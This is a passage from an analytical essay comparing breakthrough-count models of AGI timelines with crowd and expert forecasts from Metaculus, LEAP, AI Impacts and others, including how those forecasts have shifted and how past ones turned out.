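| Five breakthroughs, rate estimated from the running example with a Jeffreys prior | 15 years | 24 years | 39 years |

A threshold of five breakthroughs matches the experts' forecasts about as well as a threshold of two if the forecaster averages over the rates that fit Alexander's three dates. With only the running example's best rate, a threshold of five gives about the right median, but the quartiles are too close together, which seems to favour a threshold of two. Averaging widens the forecast because it accounts for uncertainty about the rate.

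The spread of a crowd's forecasts doesn't determine a unique threshold, because a small threshold with a slow, known rate and a larger threshold with a faster, uncertain rate can give nearly the same quartiles. The two models differ more over the next five years, when the two-breakthrough model gives a 5% chance of AGI and the five-breakthrough model gives 1.6%. But a LEAP expert's probability for that period would have to be very precise to distinguish between them.

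The two-breakthrough model also matches only the experts' conditional dates, which assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The model gives a 97% chance of that, compared with the experts' 80%. Multiplying the experts' quartiles by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A two-breakthrough model with a mean gap of 17.5 years comes close to those three points but still gives a 92% chance by 2100. To match the experts' 80% as well, the model needs to include some very slow breakthrough rates or some chance that AGI never comes.

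Disagreement within a crowd can also make its average forecast misleading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If half a crowd is sure that AGI needs one breakthrough and the other half is sure it needs five, their average chance of AGI within ten years is 44% at the running example's rate. That is between the chances for two breakthroughs (56%) and three (29%), although nobody in the crowd thinks AGI needs two or three.

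With these limits in mind, the median alone can be converted into a threshold at the running example's rate:

| Crowd forecast | Median wait | Closest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | 4.3 years | 1 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 18 years | 4 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 21 years | 4 |
| LEAP experts | 24 years | 5 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | 74 years | 14 |

The table omits the Metaculus question on weakly general AI because the crowd's median wait is about 14 months, and the running example gives only a 19% chance of even one breakthrough in that time. A count-based forecaster can match the crowd's 50% only by giving a substantial chance to a threshold of zero, meaning that no further breakthroughs are needed.

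The 14 breakthroughs at the other end probably don't represent 14 missing ideas. Employers need time to adopt a technology, and any delay increases the number of breakthroughs implied by the constant-rate model. LEAP's five may also include such delays. The median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but didn't expect AGI until 2050. The 20 years in between could be needed to develop new ideas, to achieve whatever software tasks don't measure, or to lower costs.

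Cybernews came closer to asking about the threshold itself when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the researchers, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the researchers gave both answers. Someone can consistently expect AGI soon and think it needs a breakthrough if the threshold is one, because the running example gives a 61% chance of a breakthrough within five years.

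### Whether agreement would be evidence

Agreement between a breakthrough count and a crowd forecast means little if the forecaster was free to choose how many breakthroughs the milestone requires. At the running example's rate, each extra breakthrough required adds about 5.3 years to the median forecast. The forecaster can therefore choose a threshold that gives a median within 2.7 years of any crowd median more than about a year away.

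The test is more demanding if someone names the threshold first. In January 2026, Hassabis spoke of one or two more big breakthroughs. The running example would have converted this into a median between late 2029 and the start of 2035. The Metaculus median for general AI was within this range before and after his remark. But a range of more than five years is easy to hit, and people who forecast AGI on Metaculus probably follow what Hassabis says.

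Models and crowd forecasts sometimes agree because one influenced the other. Maresca's curves resemble the Metaculus forecast because Maresca chose the parameters to fit it. Some Samotsvety members gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and to semi-informative priors such as Davidson's, which would partly explain any resemblance between their dates and those of a Davidson-style model.

The resemblance can also come from how analysts process survey answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's three answers before combining them. This is the distribution of the waiting time for k breakthroughs, except that k need not be a whole number. A survey curve can therefore have the shape of a breakthrough model even if no respondent thought about breakthroughs. The fitted curve also rules out the possibility that HLMI never arrives, because the probability it gives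 always approaches 100%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) identifies the choice of curve and the method of combining people's curves as the two steps that require judgement.

Sarma and colleagues argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models support each other because all three have moved towards earlier dates. But the methods share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Researchers read about compute trends, and forecasters on Metaculus read both the surveys and the models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world.

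Shared information quickly reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of r. Averaging them multiplies the standard error by:

√((1 + r)/2)

Averaging cuts the standard error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 5% if their correlation, r, is 0.8. Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts until some of them resolve.

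Scott Alexander's forecast is a useful comparison because he wrote the list behind the running example but did not use it to choose his dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases these dates mainly on the trend in the length of task that AI can complete. AGI could arrive sooner if AI research speeds itself up, or later if computing power runs short or AI lacks some ability such as continuous learning.

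Alexander's quartiles are about 1, 8 and 19 years from 2026. Requiring two breakthroughs at the running example's rate gives quartiles of 5, 9 and 14 years. The medians are close, and here at least the two forecasts rest on different evidence. But Alexander's interquartile range is about twice as wide, and two is again the threshold that happens to fit the median.

### How the dates have moved

Crowd dates have moved a long way since 2020, and not always in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. The question on general AI opened in August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), which shows a median of April 2030 in or before February 2025. By the end of October 2025, a related question page by Anthony (2020) showed June 2033. The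 median then moved back to almost where it had been:

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Middle half of the distribution | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 11.5 years |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 16.7 years |
| About July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 8.5 years |

The median wait fell from 7.6 years in October 2025 to 4.3 in July 2026. With a fixed threshold, a constant-rate model would need a 77% higher breakthrough rate to produce the same change. Nothing on Alexander's list happened in those nine months, so the running example's forecast would have moved slightly later instead.

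The median for weakly general AI also moved later and then earlier, but by less. An early median on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was December 2026. Around June 2026, the median was June 2028, and about a month later it was September 2027.

Individual forecasters followed a similar path. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks AGI predictions, found that most people moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and others moved theirs later. Everyone in the tracker who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The median AGI date of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*.

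In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward much further because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They now think AI will probably replace the human researchers at a leading AI company in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had previously been the earliest in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

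Researchers' forecasts in surveys barely changed for six years, then quickly moved earlier. Portfolio gives the median for HLMI as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Differences in wording cannot explain the change, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the earlier questions almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues questioned the same 49 researchers in 2016 and 2019, and the group's forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

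### How past forecasts turned out

No crowd forecast of AGI has been settled yet, but many forecasts of smaller milestones have. The 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 of these milestones and produced a date for each by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared these dates with what had happened and concluded that the researchers as a group had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. He acknowledged that deciding when AI first achieved something is difficult and subjective.

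Single forecasts can change a lot even when their average does not. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller was 2059. Three years later, respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues said 2034. This 25-year change may have been a reaction to language models built on the transformer, which is one of the breakthroughs on Alexander's list. Forecasts of HLMI hardly changed over the same period.

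The AI Digest survey tested forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
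| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only one was badly wrong. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The respondents expected AI to advance quickly, so general scepticism does not explain why they underestimated revenue.

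Accuracy over one year is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made one-year forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how relevant those scores are to AGI. Samotsvety's track record has a similar limit, since it comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

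Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the spring, LEAP's experts predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR added a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

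Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, 28 years before that date. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast favoured the outcome that occurred, but it suggests few panellists expected success within about a year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of success by December 2027 at 7%.

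One well-known crowd forecast was too early. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but the question was still open nine months after that date. The question's criteria may be part of the reason. A trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI in 2025 because of the requirements involving *Montezuma's Revenge* and a single unified system, neither of which has much to do with how useful AI had become. A median should also be too early half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of bias.

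No breakthrough-count forecast has a comparable record. Refitting the running example from earlier dates, as above, does not count as a prediction, because Alexander wrote the list it uses afterwards. For a fair test, someone would have to publish a rate and a standard for what counts as a breakthrough, then let others decide when the next one has arrived. At the running example's rate, this would give about one result every five years, whereas the AI Digest survey had seven numerical results after one year, counting one on public concern about technology.

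The crowds' record is a reason to doubt LEAP's later dates, because experts who underestimated progress over one or two years may also be underestimating it over 25. But AI has improved fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as benchmarks and mathematics problems. If AGI depends more on abilities that are hard to test, the crowds could have underestimated progress on benchmarks and still be about right on AGI.

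### Quick updates and visible assumptions

A crowd's main advantage is that it can use anything its members know. A forecaster on Metaculus can respond to a new model, a shortage of chips or a war on the day the news comes out. Samotsvety's members estimated that AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan. A breakthrough count doesn't account for such a conflict, and it changes only when a list-maker adds an entry or another year passes without one.

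Quick updates can also be too large. Lifland and colleagues published new dates five days after METR's report on Anthropic, calling them a quick response that might contain modelling errors. Mother Jones notes that the report measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One sceptic thought the report left out too much to be convincing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

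A forecaster who counts breakthroughs and accepts METR's estimate has to decide whether it raises the breakthrough rate and by how much. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting date can identify which number led to it and recalculate the forecast with a different one.

A crowd's median is harder to check in this way, because its members may have reached the same date for incompatible reasons. Some crowds do record their reasoning. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from LEAP's panellists to find out why some expected fast progress and others slow. But a panellist's forecast doesn't have to follow from their explanation, whereas a count-based forecaster must state a rate and a threshold to get a date.
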